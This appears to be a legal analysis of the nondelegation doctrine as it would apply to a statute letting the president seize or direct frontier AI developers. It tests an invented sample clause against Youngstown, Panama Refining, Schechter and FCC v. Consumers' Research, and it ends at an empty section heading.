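# How specific Congress must be when it authorizes federal control of AI companies

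## The rule against delegating legislative power

In the United States, Congress makes federal law and the president carries it out. The nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that Congress may not give its legislative power to another body. Congress may leave broad discretion to the president and federal agencies if the statute gives them enough guidance, and most disputes under the doctrine are about how much guidance is enough. A takeover statute, meaning a law that lets the executive branch seize an AI developer or direct its operations, would raise the same question. The most likely targets would be frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

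Early in 2026, defense officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to give the military wider use of Anthropic's AI products without the company's approval (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). In June, President Donald Trump said the government may take equity stakes in Anthropic and two of its rivals, OpenAI and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026).

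### What federal control can mean

The usual word for federal control of an AI company is "nationalization", and it is a slippery one. In The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, formal seizure is only the outer edge of a range of measures, and the practical question is who has custody of a model, who may use it and who decides on its release. (The same article quotes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which could mean nearly anything.)

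Ownership is the most familiar measure. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. Earlier that year it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which reportedly gives it a permanent say over decisions such as moving the company abroad or cutting planned investment. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell 2025) describes both deals. *Soft Nationalization*, an online essay on how Washington might control AI labs, rightly separates owning frontier AI from controlling it, since a government may have no say in a company's decisions despite holding a tenth of its shares, or may control them all without holding any.

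The executive could also replace a developer's managers, or keep them and direct their work. Or it could order the company to do particular work and leave the rest of the business alone. The Defense Production Act already contains powers of this kind. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, the act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and require a capable company to accept and perform contracts. During the Korean War, the government used the act to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production.

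Two further measures are more particular to AI. Officials could demand a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves. With a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware, the government could run the model without the developer's help. The company would keep its offices, staff and shareholders but lose exclusive control of its main asset. Officials could also order the company to stop training, in which case the government would acquire nothing.

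Intel and U.S. Steel formally agreed to the government's stakes in them, and Harrell thinks companies that agree, even under pressure, are unlikely to sue. Courts are therefore more likely to test the constitutional limits when a developer refuses.

### Why a president needs a statute

The leading case on seizure without consent is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). American troops were fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before the deadline, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. The shareholders kept their shares, and Truman's order allowed the companies to continue paying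 dividends. But Sawyer could set the terms of employment and overrule the managers on anything else.

The companies sued, and six of the nine justices sided with them. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. The government did not rely on any statute. Two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that Truman had not met them, and its lawyers called the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act of 1950, too cumbersome for the crisis. (Congress let the title containing that procedure lapse in June 1953 and has since repealed it.) In 1947, Congress had also voted down a proposal to let the president seize plants in labor emergencies.

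The president's authority therefore had to come from the Constitution. The government pointed to his role as commander in chief, but Black answered that keeping labor disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". Black had no doubt that Congress could authorize the taking of private property for public use, but Truman had acted alone. Black thought Truman's order resembled a statute because it gave reasons for a policy, proclaimed the policy as a rule and authorized an official to issue further rules under it.

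This complaint also matters for AI. If Congress let the president take over any AI company for any reason the president thought good, the president would have the permission that Truman lacked, but the policy would still be the president's own. Black did not have to consider a statute like that.

Justice Robert Jackson joined Black's opinion and added his own, which is now better known. He sorted presidential action into three categories. When Congress has authorized the action, the president's authority is at its maximum, because it includes the president's own constitutional powers "plus all that Congress can delegate". When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has only those constitutional powers, though in a "zone of twilight" both branches may have authority and the outcome tends to depend on events. When the president acts against the will of Congress, the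 president has only the powers that Congress cannot restrict. Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, where presidential authority is weakest, because Congress had provided three other procedures and Truman had used none.

A takeover statute would put the president in the strongest position. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would have "the strongest of presumptions" behind it. But his phrase "all that Congress can delegate" implies that Congress cannot delegate some powers. He had little occasion to say which ones, because the president in that case had acted without a statute.

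The other opinions leave some room for a president acting alone. Justice Harold Burton noted that the case did not involve an imminent invasion or attack. Justice Tom Clark thought that the president has independent power in a grave emergency, so long as Congress has not laid down a procedure for it. The three dissenters would have let the seizure stand. So a president who seized an AI developer during an attack would have an argument for acting without a statute. A statute would be a much safer legal basis for a takeover on the ground that a model has become too dangerous or too useful to leave in private hands.

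### The vesting clause and the intelligible principle

Article I, Section 1 of the Constitution, which lawyers call the vesting clause, places "All legislative Powers herein granted" in Congress. The clause doesn't mention delegation, so the ban is an inference. Because the Constitution assigns legislative power to Congress, Congress may not pass it on, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

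In *Article I, Section 1*, William Eskridge and Neomi Rao disagree about why it matters who writes the rules. Rao, a federal appeals judge, argues that lawmaking by a large elected body rests on popular consent, forces members to compromise and is harder for small factions to capture, and that open-ended delegation lets agencies bypass that process. Eskridge, a law professor at Yale, reads the clause vesting legislative power in Congress more loosely. In his view, Congress is the supreme lawmaker and may delegate, and the courts should hold officials strictly to whatever limits Congress has set. The two disagree about what the rule against delegation should be, but they largely agree that the Supreme Court has affirmed it for generations and almost never used it to strike down a statute.

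The test that the Supreme Court still uses comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Company v. United States* (1928), a dispute over an import duty. In the Tariff Act of 1922, Congress told the president to adjust a duty whenever it failed to equalize the costs of producing an article in the United States and in the principal competing country. For barium dioxide, a chemical, that country was Germany, and Congress had set the duty at four cents a pound. President Calvin Coolidge raised it to six by proclamation in May 1924. The customs collector charged the company the higher duty on barium dioxide it imported into New York, and the company objected that Congress had given its power to tax to the president.

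Congress had limited the president's power in several ways. No change could exceed 50 percent of the rate in the act, so Coolidge's increase from four cents to six was the maximum allowed. The Tariff Commission first had to investigate production costs, give public notice and hear the interested parties. The president could not move goods between the dutiable list and the free list, and had to modify or end a change once the cost difference behind it had shifted. He still had some discretion, because he could consider "any other advantages or disadvantages in competition" when comparing costs. The importer's lawyer argued that nobody can work out a cost difference without using discretion at every stage.

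Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for the Court, upheld the act. He conceded that the exact difference might be hard to calculate, but said it was perfectly clear what Congress wanted the president to measure. Taft wrote that Congress does not give away its legislative power if it lays down "by legislative act an intelligible principle" that the official must follow. Congress could never set every railway rate itself, so it had required rates to be just and reasonable and left a commission to apply that rule. Taft saw no reason to treat customs duties differently. He also borrowed a distinction from an Ohio judge, who had written that a legislature may not delegate discretion over what the law shall be, but may delegate discretion over how to execute it. This distinction is hard to apply because an official who decides what rate is "reasonable" does a little of both.

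Taft found support in *Field v. Clark* (1892), a case about an earlier tariff. Congress had exempted sugar, coffee and a few other goods from duties, but had told the president to suspend the exemption for any country whose own duties on American products he found unequal and unreasonable. Congress had also set the duties that would apply during a suspension. The Court regarded the president as an agent who determined that an event had occurred, after which the will of Congress took effect.

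The Supreme Court used a slightly fuller version of the test in *Consumers' Research*. Under that version, a statute supplies an intelligible principle if it sets out both the general policy that the official must pursue and the boundaries of the official's authority. The 1922 tariff's policy was to equalize production costs, and its plainest boundary was the 50 percent limit.

### Three separate questions

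A developer that fought a takeover in court could raise three kinds of objection, which are easy to run together.

A company challenging federal control could argue that no statute grants the power. Truman's lawyers had no answer to this objection when they defended his seizure of the steel mills in 1952. The objection is stronger today because, under the major questions doctrine, courts will not read a power of vast economic or political significance into unclear statutory words. If the government loses on this ground, it can ask Congress for clearer words.

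A challenger could argue that the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from granting the power in those terms, however clear they are. For example, a law saying "the President may do anything to any AI company" would be clear, but courts would almost certainly strike it down because it contains no principle for the president to follow or for a court to apply.

A company could also argue that the takeover violates its rights. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and forbids it to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. A precise statute would not defeat these claims, and the government would still owe the owners money. Paying them also would not make up for a lack of legal authority. In *Youngstown*, the government suggested that the steel companies could seek compensation later if the seizure proved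 unlawful. The Supreme Court doubted that they could, and ruled on the seizure itself.

The rest of this discussion covers what Congress has to write. The statute must actually grant the power, and it must do so in terms that Congress is allowed to use. Compensation and due process are left aside because each has a large body of law of its own.

### A sample clause

It helps to have one concrete text to try against each doctrine. The following clause is an invention for that purpose, and no member of Congress has to answer for it:

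> When the President finds that a developer's AI system endangers national security, the President may take control of the developer and direct its operations.

The words before the second "the President" are the trigger, the condition that must hold before the executive may act. The remaining words confer the control powers, meaning what the executive may then do to the company. The distinction matters because Congress can be specific about only one of them. For instance, a precise definition of a dangerous AI system would not limit what the president may do to the company that built it.

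In the 1922 tariff act, Congress limited both the trigger and the power. The trigger was a gap in production costs, which investigators could at least try to measure, and the president could change a duty by no more than half. The sample clause does not define danger, set a required likelihood, or identify any evidence for the president to consult. It also provides for no investigation by a commission and no hearing for the developer. The tariff act used "shall", so a president who found a cost gap had to correct it, while "may" in the sample clause would let the president take over one dangerous developer and spare another.

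The control powers are just as open-ended. "Direct its operations" would seem to cover compulsory orders and a halt to training, and probably an order to copy the weights onto a government server. It is unclear whether "take control" extends to acquiring the shares. The clause also has no end date and no provision for returning the company. Even Truman's order required the secretary to return each mill once he judged that the national defense no longer required the government to run it.

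A lawyer could still defend the clause. It names a purpose of a sort, national security, and it lets the president act only against a developer whose system the president has found to be dangerous. The Supreme Court wrote in 2025 that it has almost always found enough guidance in the statutes it reviewed, so even a clause with this little detail is not obviously void.

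## Statutes that gave no standard: Panama Refining and Schechter

The Supreme Court has only twice struck down a statutory provision for delegating legislative power to the executive. Both provisions were in the National Industrial Recovery Act, which Congress passed in June 1933 to revive industry during the Great Depression. The Court struck down one in January 1935 and the other in May. These decisions are the strongest evidence of when a statute gives the executive too little guidance.

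### The ban on hot oil

The earlier case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*. Oil was so plentiful in 1933 that crude had fallen to ten cents a barrel, according to the encyclopedia entry *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan 293 U.S. 388 (1935)*. States limited how much each producer could pump, but some producers ignored the limits and shipped the surplus, which the industry called "hot oil", across state lines. In section 9(c) of the act, Congress authorized the president to prohibit those shipments. Anyone who disobeyed the order risked a fine of up to $1,000, six months in prison, or both.

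President Franklin Roosevelt imposed the ban less than four weeks after the act became law. The Interior Department then told producers to file monthly statements under oath about their wells and deliveries. Several Texas oil companies sued, complaining among other things that federal agents had come onto their land, gauged their tanks and dug up their pipelines.

Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for eight of the nine justices, looked in the statute for a policy on hot oil, a standard to govern the president's choice, and a finding, or determination, that the president had to make before acting. He found none of them. Congress had defined the oil precisely enough, but it had not said in what circumstances the president should ban the shipments, or even whether it wanted a ban. Roosevelt could have acted at once, waited a year or done nothing, and a court would have had no basis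 for saying he had disobeyed Congress.

Hughes then checked whether the rest of the act supplied the missing standard. Some nearby provisions did limit the president, but on matters other than hot oil. For example, the president could ask for a holding company to be separated from its pipeline company only if the pipeline company's unfair practices or exorbitant rates tended to create a monopoly. Another section let him restrict imports that endangered an industry code only after a Tariff Commission investigation and a finding about the underlying facts.

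The government's best hope was section 1, which declared the policy of the whole act. Congress wanted to remove obstructions to commerce, reduce unemployment, raise purchasing power, make the fullest possible use of industrial capacity and conserve natural resources, among other things. Some of these aims conflicted, since running an oil well at full capacity would work against conserving oil. Congress also wanted to avoid undue restrictions on production "except as may be temporarily required", but did not indicate when that might be. The president did not have to choose among the aims or say which one he was pursuing. Hughes therefore treated section 1 as an introduction that left later sections to set the policy on each subject.

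The government also argued that a president can be assumed to act in the public interest. Hughes replied that good motives are no substitute for constitutional authority. He reasoned that if Congress could hand over this decision, it could hand over the same decision about any other commodity to any official or board it liked, and no limit on delegation would remain.

Hughes also objected that Roosevelt's order contained no findings and no reasons. Even if a very generous reader could find some conditions in section 1, Hughes thought they would have no effect unless the president determined that they existed and showed that he had done so.

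### Cardozo's dissent

Justice Benjamin Cardozo was the only dissenter, and he called his disagreement narrow. He accepted that the act needed a reasonably clear standard but thought it had one. He argued that the act, read as a whole, told the president to ban hot oil whenever conditions in the industry led him to believe that a ban would advance the policies in section 1. Congress had expressly tied several other presidential powers to those policies, and Cardozo could not believe it meant anything different for oil. He also relied on the rule that courts should prefer a constitutional reading of a statute to an unconstitutional one if both are reasonable.

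Cardozo answered the complaint about conflicting aims by arguing that all of them served industrial recovery, and that a temporary cut in oil output might help production in the long run. He pointed to the law-abiding dealers who had to compete with lawbreakers, and to the waste of the Texas fields. In his view, the president's job was to study those facts, and Congress could not have known in 1933 how many states would adopt valid quotas or how many producers would obey them.

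This standard would have been easy to meet. Cardozo said that a ban would fail if the president justified it by the needs of the gold standard or peace in Europe. But a challenger would have to show that no rational connection to the act's policies was possible. He also thought the president did not need to write down his findings, because courts had long presumed that a president using a statutory power had made due inquiry.

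Cardozo accepted such a loose standard because the power was narrow. Congress had named one commodity and one response, a ban on shipping it. The president had some choice about when to impose it, Cardozo wrote, "but none whatever as to the means". The president had no "roving commission" to look for evils and do as he pleased about them.

Modern courts often read statutes the way Cardozo read this one. *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (Whittingham 2025) describes how courts continue to save statutes through interpretation. The oil provision, section 9(c), might well survive if it were first challenged today. But the Supreme Court has not rejected the result, and in *Consumers' Research* it still described section 9(c) as a grant with no criterion and no policy.

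### Codes of fair competition

Under section 3 of the act, which was far more ambitious, a trade association could draft a "code of fair competition" for its industry, and the president could approve it as binding law. He could add conditions or grant exemptions as he saw fit. If an industry had no approved code, he could write one himself. Each violation in or affecting interstate commerce was a crime with a fine of up to $500, and each day it continued was a separate offense.

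The code at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935) governed the live poultry business in and around New York City. Trade associations representing about 90 percent of the business sponsored it. The code set a forty-hour week for most workers and a minimum wage of fifty cents an hour, barred employees under sixteen, and based the number of workers a slaughterhouse had to employ on its sales volume. It also required retailers and butchers to accept whatever birds came in a coop or half coop, except culls, instead of choosing individual birds.

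The Schechters ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. A federal trial court convicted them on eighteen counts of violating the code and one of conspiracy. Ten of the counts were for letting customers choose individual chickens. One was for selling an unfit chicken, conduct one would expect a code of fair competition to forbid.

The Court unanimously threw out the convictions. Hughes, again writing for the Court, began with the words "fair competition", which Congress had not defined. American courts did have a settled idea of *unfair* competition. It mainly meant passing off one's goods as a rival's, though judges had extended it to some other misconduct. The phrase would have limited the codes if they could only forbid such practices, but the government did not claim that. A code could contain anything that would tend to advance the policies in section 1, and the government's own brief said those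 policies had a single goal, the rehabilitation of industry. That goal could justify a minimum wage as well as a rule about chickens, so "fair competition" meant whatever rules the drafters proposed and the president approved.

Unlike the oil provision, section 3 required findings. Before approving a code, the president had to find that its sponsors were truly representative and admitted members on equitable terms, and that the code was not designed to promote monopoly or crush small firms. These findings covered only the code's sponsors and one kind of harm it might do, leaving nearly everything else open. The last required finding was that the code would tend to advance the act's policy. Hughes thought this was an opinion about the likely effect of a set of laws, even though Congress called it a finding.

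Congress had used a similar phrase in the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which outlawed "unfair methods of competition", and the Court had accepted it although nobody could define it exactly. Procedure was an important difference between the two laws. Under the 1914 act, the commission had to issue a formal complaint, give notice, hold a hearing and support its findings with evidence, and the courts could review the result. The phrase acquired a meaning as the commission applied it to particular businesses. Section 3 had no comparable process. Officials could study a proposed code and report on it, but the president could ignore them.

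Roosevelt had held hearings on the poultry code, and his order of approval included the required findings. Neither helped, because the issue was what Congress had required. Hughes also said that the two laws differed in subject matter as well as procedure, because the commission decided whether particular conduct was unfair, while the codes created new rules for whole trades. So a hearing requirement alone would probably not have saved section 3.

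The government argued more broadly that the people in an industry understood its problems best and should help write its rules. Hughes answered that Congress could not turn trade associations into legislatures. (The following year, in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.*, the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest.) The government also asked the justices to consider the economic crisis Congress had faced. Hughes agreed that a crisis may call for unusual remedies, but wrote that "Extraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power."

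Cardozo now agreed with the result. In a separate opinion, which Justice Harlan Fiske Stone joined, he wrote that he still thought the oil decision had gone too far, but that this statute gave the president a "roving commission" that the oil statute had not. He would have allowed Congress to let the president identify and forbid unfair practices, even if trade groups advised him, as long as they did no more than that. But under section 3 a code could include anything that might make an industry more prosperous, which he called "delegation running riot". The poultry code, for example, banned letting customers pick their chickens, an established practice that nobody had shown to be dishonest or oppressive.

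### When to act and what to order

Hughes explained how the cases differed. In section 9(c), Congress had defined the conduct that the president could ban, and the dispute was over his freedom to ban it or leave it alone. Section 3 raised what Hughes called a "more fundamental" problem, because Congress had not adequately defined what the rules could be about.

The sample clause can be set beside both provisions:

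| | Section 9(c): hot oil | Section 3: industry codes | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the president may act | Whenever he chooses | When an industry group applies, after a complaint, or on his own initiative | After finding that an AI system endangers national security |
| What he may order | One ban, on shipping oil produced above state limits | Almost any rule that promotes industrial recovery | Control of the developer and direction of its operations |
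| Required finding | None | Sponsors are representative, no design to promote monopoly, code advances the act's policy | Danger to national security |
| Stated penalty | Fine, prison or both | Fine for each offense | None |

The clause is better than section 9(c) on when to act, because it requires the president to make a finding about a particular developer's system. It also has only one purpose, so the president cannot choose among competing aims as he could under section 1.

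The finding is still loose. Whether a model can write software that breaks into a power company's computers is a factual question that a test could help answer. Whether this "endangers national security" also depends on how much risk the country should accept, and a court might regard the answer as an opinion of the kind Hughes dismissed in *Schechter*. The word "may" is another weakness, because it permits action without requiring it. Neither problem is clearly fatal. The Court accepted a similar judgment in *Field v. Clark* about whether foreign duties were unreasonable, and the government's lawyers in *Schechter* listed many valid statutes that also let officials choose whether to act.

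The words about control are more vulnerable to challenge. If the president found that a model could help attackers shut down the power grid, the clause would let him order the developer to withdraw the model, dismiss its researchers, or build something else entirely. The finding would not help a court decide which of these orders Congress had authorized. This is close to the defect in section 3, and it should worry even a judge who shares Cardozo's views. Cardozo accepted a statute that was vague about when the president could act because Congress had specified what he could do. The clause is slightly less vague about when he can act, but it leaves what he can do almost entirely open.

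The clause can be defended in two ways. First, it applies only to AI developers, and only to one whose system the president has found dangerous. Section 3 reached trades and industries throughout the country, and Hughes counted that breadth against it. Second, a lawyer could argue that running one company is management, while writing a code for an industry is legislation. The 1935 opinions do not settle this point. The distinction is fair but not safe to rely on, because Justice Black thought that Truman's order to seize the steel mills resembled a statute, even though it covered only the companies it named.

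The other defense is to read the clause narrowly. A court could hold that the president may direct a developer's operations only as far as necessary to remove the danger he has found. That reading would allow an order to withdraw the dangerous model but not an order to write accounting software for the Treasury. Cardozo's method in Panama Refining supports such a reading. But the judge would have to supply a limit that Congress left out, and the plain meaning of "direct its operations" is broader. Congress could avoid the problem by listing the orders the president may give.

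### Is "endangers national security" enough?

Defenders of the clause can reply that "endangers national security" is more than Congress wrote in either of the provisions the Court struck down. That is correct for the oil provision, Section 9(c), which had no condition.

Congress wrote much more for section 3 than the sample clause contains, including several findings, a ban on monopolies and a long statement of purposes. The Supreme Court struck down the section anyway because those details barely limited what the codes could contain. "Endangers national security" has the same shortcoming, because it limits when the government can use the control powers but not what those powers allow.

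An older statute is a better precedent for the defenders. In 1794, Congress let the president lay an embargo on ships in American ports "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require". "Public safety" is no more exact than "national security", and Cardozo cited the act in his dissent as an example of a broad delegation. Hughes gave it less weight. He noted that no court had ruled on the early embargo laws, that they carried out policies Congress had repeatedly declared, and that they related to the president's conduct of foreign affairs. Congress had also defined the measure, an embargo, and set time limits that the sample clause lacks. The president could impose an embargo only while Congress was out of session, and it had to end within fifteen days of the start of the next session.

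Unlike both 1935 provisions, the clause has no criminal penalty, which could help the government. In *Panama Refining*, Hughes insisted that the president had to show the basis for his order when people could be punished for disobeying it. In *Schechter*, he stressed that businesses could be prosecuted for violating codes they had never agreed to. But his main objection in both cases was that Congress had left the policy to someone else, and that objection would apply equally to an order that a court enforced by injunction. A real takeover statute would probably also need some penalty for managers who refused to cooperate, which would make it look more like the statutes that failed.

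### Whether the two cases are relics

Both decisions came in one year and concerned one unusual law, so they can look like exceptions. Hughes called section 3 "without precedent", and the act was badly administered. The companies in the oil litigation were in part attacking a paragraph of the petroleum code that an executive order had already deleted, and neither they, the prosecutors nor the lower courts knew it. The Schechters' lawyers complained that the codes were so numerous and changed so often that an ordinary citizen could not find out what the laws were. *Schechter* also rested on a second, independent ground, that Congress had no power to regulate these local wages and sales at all.

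Later cases also support this view. Whittingham notes that the Court has not struck down a federal statute on this basis since 1935, and cites a 2017 article by Keith Whittington and Jason Iuliano that describes the usual pattern, in which every few years an appeals court invalidates a statute for improper delegation and the Supreme Court reverses the decision. A company that relied on the 1935 cases alone would be unlikely to win.

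But Whittingham also points out that none of the later decisions rules out another such result. Hughes did not rest his reasoning on the peculiarities of the Recovery Act, either. He wrote in *Panama Refining* that the importance of the particular statute was beside the point. In 2025, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court's majority that the two decisions "offer object lessons" about how much latitude Congress can give, and she described the statute in *Schechter* as "even worse" than the one in *Panama Refining*. Justice Neil Gorsuch also relied on *Schechter* in his dissent.

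The Court has struck down no statute on this ground since 1935, which may be partly because Congress seldom writes provisions this bare. Most statutes the Court has upheld had surrounding text that gave meaning to their vague phrases. In *Consumers' Research*, for instance, Kagan explained that the Court had upheld "public interest" because the rest of the statute showed what kind of interest Congress meant. The sample clause has no surrounding text, so a court that wanted to uphold it would have very little from which to infer a standard.

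## What counts as enough guidance after FCC v. Consumers' Research

The fullest recent account of the intelligible-principle test comes from *Consumers' Research*, a dispute about a charge on phone bills. The Supreme Court upheld the charge 6–3 on June 27, 2025. Justice Kagan wrote the majority opinion, and Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. The case had nothing to do with seizing companies, but Kagan and Gorsuch went through the same statute almost phrase by phrase and disagreed about most of it, so their opinions show in some detail what judges look for.

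### The test and its sliding scale

Kagan wrote that the Court has asked for a general policy, boundaries on the agency's authority, and standards that allow "the courts and the public" to tell whether the agency has followed the law. She introduced the standards with the word "similarly", so they may only be another way of asking about policy and boundaries. They are still a useful check, because a statute has no real boundary if nobody could describe an order that would violate it.

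The more power Congress confers, the more guidance it must give. Kagan took this principle from *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), a case about air-quality standards. An agency needs more guidance for action that will "affect the entire national economy" than for a narrow technical task, such as defining "country elevator," a term for a type of grain storage facility. Kagan did not specify how much guidance is needed for powers between these extremes. An analysis on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that all three main opinions in *Consumers' Research* emphasize matching guidance to power and reading vague phrases in their statutory context. It suggests that lower courts may develop both ideas.

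### A subsidy fund with no fixed size

In 1996, Congress required companies that carry interstate calls to pay into a fund for "universal service". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) spends the money on communications services for people with low incomes, rural and other high-cost areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress did not say how much to collect. Every quarter the FCC divides the programs' expected costs by the companies' expected revenue. Each company pays that share of its own expected revenue and may pass the cost on to its customers.

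The share was 25.2 percent for the first quarter of 2022. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, asked the FCC to set it at zero, arguing that Congress had given away its power to tax. The FCC let the charge stand, and the group went to court along with a phone company and several consumers. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them. It objected to the combination of Congress's grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private company to help run the fund, without deciding whether the grant was invalid by itself. The Supreme Court reversed and accepted the private company's role because the FCC kept the final decision.

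Congress had told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" to support universal service. The challengers read the word as setting only a minimum, which would let the FCC collect as much as it liked. Kagan accepted that such a power could pose a constitutional problem, but she read "sufficient" as setting a maximum too. She wrote that you would not think a friend had followed instructions if you asked for a sufficient amount of food for five people and 500 boxes of pizza arrived.

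A ceiling of this kind would not constrain the FCC if the agency could define universal service however it wished, because it could then justify any budget. Kagan therefore asked what the money had to be sufficient for, and she found limits in the rest of the statute. Congress had named the people and institutions that were to benefit. It had also told the FCC to consider whether a service was essential to education, public health or public safety, whether a substantial majority of residential customers already subscribed to it, and whether it could be available at affordable rates.

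The statute's wording was less strict than that list suggests. Congress had written that the FCC "shall consider the extent to which" a service is essential and widely used, and that services "should" be affordable. Gorsuch pointed out that the FCC had long said it must consider every criterion but that a service need not meet each one. Kagan treated the criteria as requirements because Congress had placed them in the definition of the services the FCC could fund. In her view, "consider" therefore meant checking whether a service qualified, and the government's lawyer had told the Court the same thing. Kagan also relied, as Cardozo had in 1935, on the rule that courts should prefer a reading that makes a statute constitutional.

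This reading saved the statute but reduced the FCC's freedom. Gorsuch warned that some existing broadband subsidies might now be illegal, because the FCC had acknowledged that some high-speed services it funded had not yet attracted a substantial majority of residential customers. The court might likewise uphold a takeover statute, but only by turning considerations that the president thought optional into conditions that the president has to meet.

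### Definitions that change over time

Congress called universal service an "evolving level" of services and told the FCC to revisit it periodically as technology advanced. The challengers complained that this let the FCC redefine its job. Kagan thought the instruction to evolve was itself guidance. If Congress had defined universal service as a landline in every home, the program would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could fund different services from those of 1996, but they had to meet the same criteria and go to the same beneficiaries. It could also add principles to the six Congress had listed, if they were consistent with the rest of the statute.

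This helps anyone drafting an AI law, because a fixed list of dangerous abilities could soon be out of date. Congress could let an official add to the list if Congress itself said what makes an ability dangerous enough to include. For example, the law might cover any ability that would let a small group cause mass casualties, and let the official decide which new abilities qualify.

Under the sample clause, the criterion can change with the president's idea of danger. One president could decide that a system endangers national security because it can help design a pathogen. The next could decide the same about a system because its answers make the country look weak. Neither would have to show that the technology had advanced.

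### Why a number is neither required nor enough

The challengers mainly argued that a law raising money must include a number, such as a tax rate or a cap on receipts. Kagan replied that the Court had already refused twice to make a special delegation rule for taxes, in the 1928 tariff case and in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989). Such a rule would also threaten other laws. For example, the Federal Reserve Board charges its regional banks an amount "sufficient" to cover its estimated expenses, and Congress set no figure for that charge.

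Kagan then considered a hypothetical law that let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion. The real program costs a tiny fraction of that, so the cap would never affect the FCC's decisions. The challengers' rule would still allow this law but forbid one with tight limits expressed in words. She thought this was absurd because the nondelegation doctrine is meant to restrict how much policy judgment Congress leaves to officials.

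Congress could just as easily put a meaningless number in a takeover statute. If it added "for no more than fifty years" to the sample clause, the president would have a deadline but almost no guidance. A judge could, however, enforce a rule with no number in it, such as one requiring control to end once the developer has withdrawn the dangerous model. Numbers can still help when they are tight, as the 50 percent limit in the 1922 tariff act was. A 90-day limit on a takeover would force the president to finish quickly or go back to Congress.

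In note 9 of her majority opinion, Kagan declined to decide whether two provisions of the phone statute were valid, because the challengers had attacked the charge as a whole and made no argument specific to those provisions. The provisions let the FCC pay for "additional" and "advanced" services, and the FCC had funded some of these without applying the criteria Kagan relied on. Gorsuch overstated the note, which left the question open, when he called it the first time in a long while that the Court had faced a delegation "and found no way to save it." But the majority defended the statute only about as far as its criteria applied, and the sample clause has no such criteria.

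### Gorsuch's version of the same test

Gorsuch would prefer a stricter test, but he set it aside because the challengers had not asked for it. He argued that the statute failed even the intelligible-principle test. He and Kagan agreed that Congress may not give the president unlimited discretion and that it must provide more guidance when it grants more power, but they used different examples to illustrate this. Gorsuch wrote that Congress could leave an agency wide leeway to design a tax stamp but must give "far more detailed instructions" if it wants the agency to regulate an entire industry. He cited *Schechter*, the 1935 decision on the poultry code, for the industry example.

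Kagan's example of a power that needs more guidance covers "the entire national economy", which is larger than the industry in Gorsuch's example, and the difference could matter for AI. The government could argue that one AI developer, or even all of them, is only part of the economy. Gorsuch's example would cover a statute reaching all AI developers without much argument. The majority did not adopt his wording, but Kagan did not reject it in her opinion, and she too described the *Schechter* statute as giving the president nearly free rein over trades and industries.

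Gorsuch placed the power to tax near the top of the scale. As far as he could tell, the Court had never let an agency tax people within the country unless Congress had set the rate, with a possible exception for laws that capped the total. He argued that the laws Kagan cited involved fees, which are naturally limited because the government may collect only enough to cover a particular cost or benefit. Kagan answered that the line between taxes and fees is too blurred to support his argument. Deposit insurance, for example, benefits the banks that pay for it, their customers and the public. She also accused Gorsuch of presenting a new test as the established one, which requires an intelligible principle, not a tax rate.

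Gorsuch and Kagan also disagreed about the spending evidence. Gorsuch noted that payments from the fund had grown from about $2.29 billion in 1998 to $8.59 billion in 2024, nearly double after inflation, while the share of revenue that companies owed rose from under 4 percent to nearly 37 percent. He thought this showed that the law's supposed limits had no effect. Kagan replied that some of the programs were only starting in 1998, and that since 1999 the charges had gone from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion, adjusted for inflation. Gorsuch conceded that falling revenue from phone calls explained part of the rise in the share companies owed. The spending figures are weak evidence for either side, because an agency's spending depends on its own choices as well as on any limits in the law.

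Gorsuch's argument about borrowed phrases is more relevant to AI. Courts have accepted "just and reasonable" as a standard for the prices of regulated monopolies because the phrase had a long legal history in that field. Elsewhere, Gorsuch wrote, it may mean little more than an instruction to "go forth and do good." The Court had likewise found "public interest" adequate for awarding broadcast licenses but inadequate for raising revenue. Kagan agreed that context matters and thought the phone statute provided enough. On either view, the drafters of the sample clause would have to show what "national security" means when the government is deciding how to run a software company. Pointing to other laws that use the phrase would not be enough.

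Gorsuch also defended the absurdly high $5 trillion cap. He argued that members of Congress would have to explain a vote for it to their constituents, and that this prospect would keep the law from passing. He was right that even a generous limit can make members more accountable. But it gives judges very little to apply, and Kagan's test mainly concerns whether judges have a standard they can apply. Ideally, a takeover statute would make members vote on which companies the government may run and for how long, and would also give courts something to enforce.

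### Kavanaugh's two points

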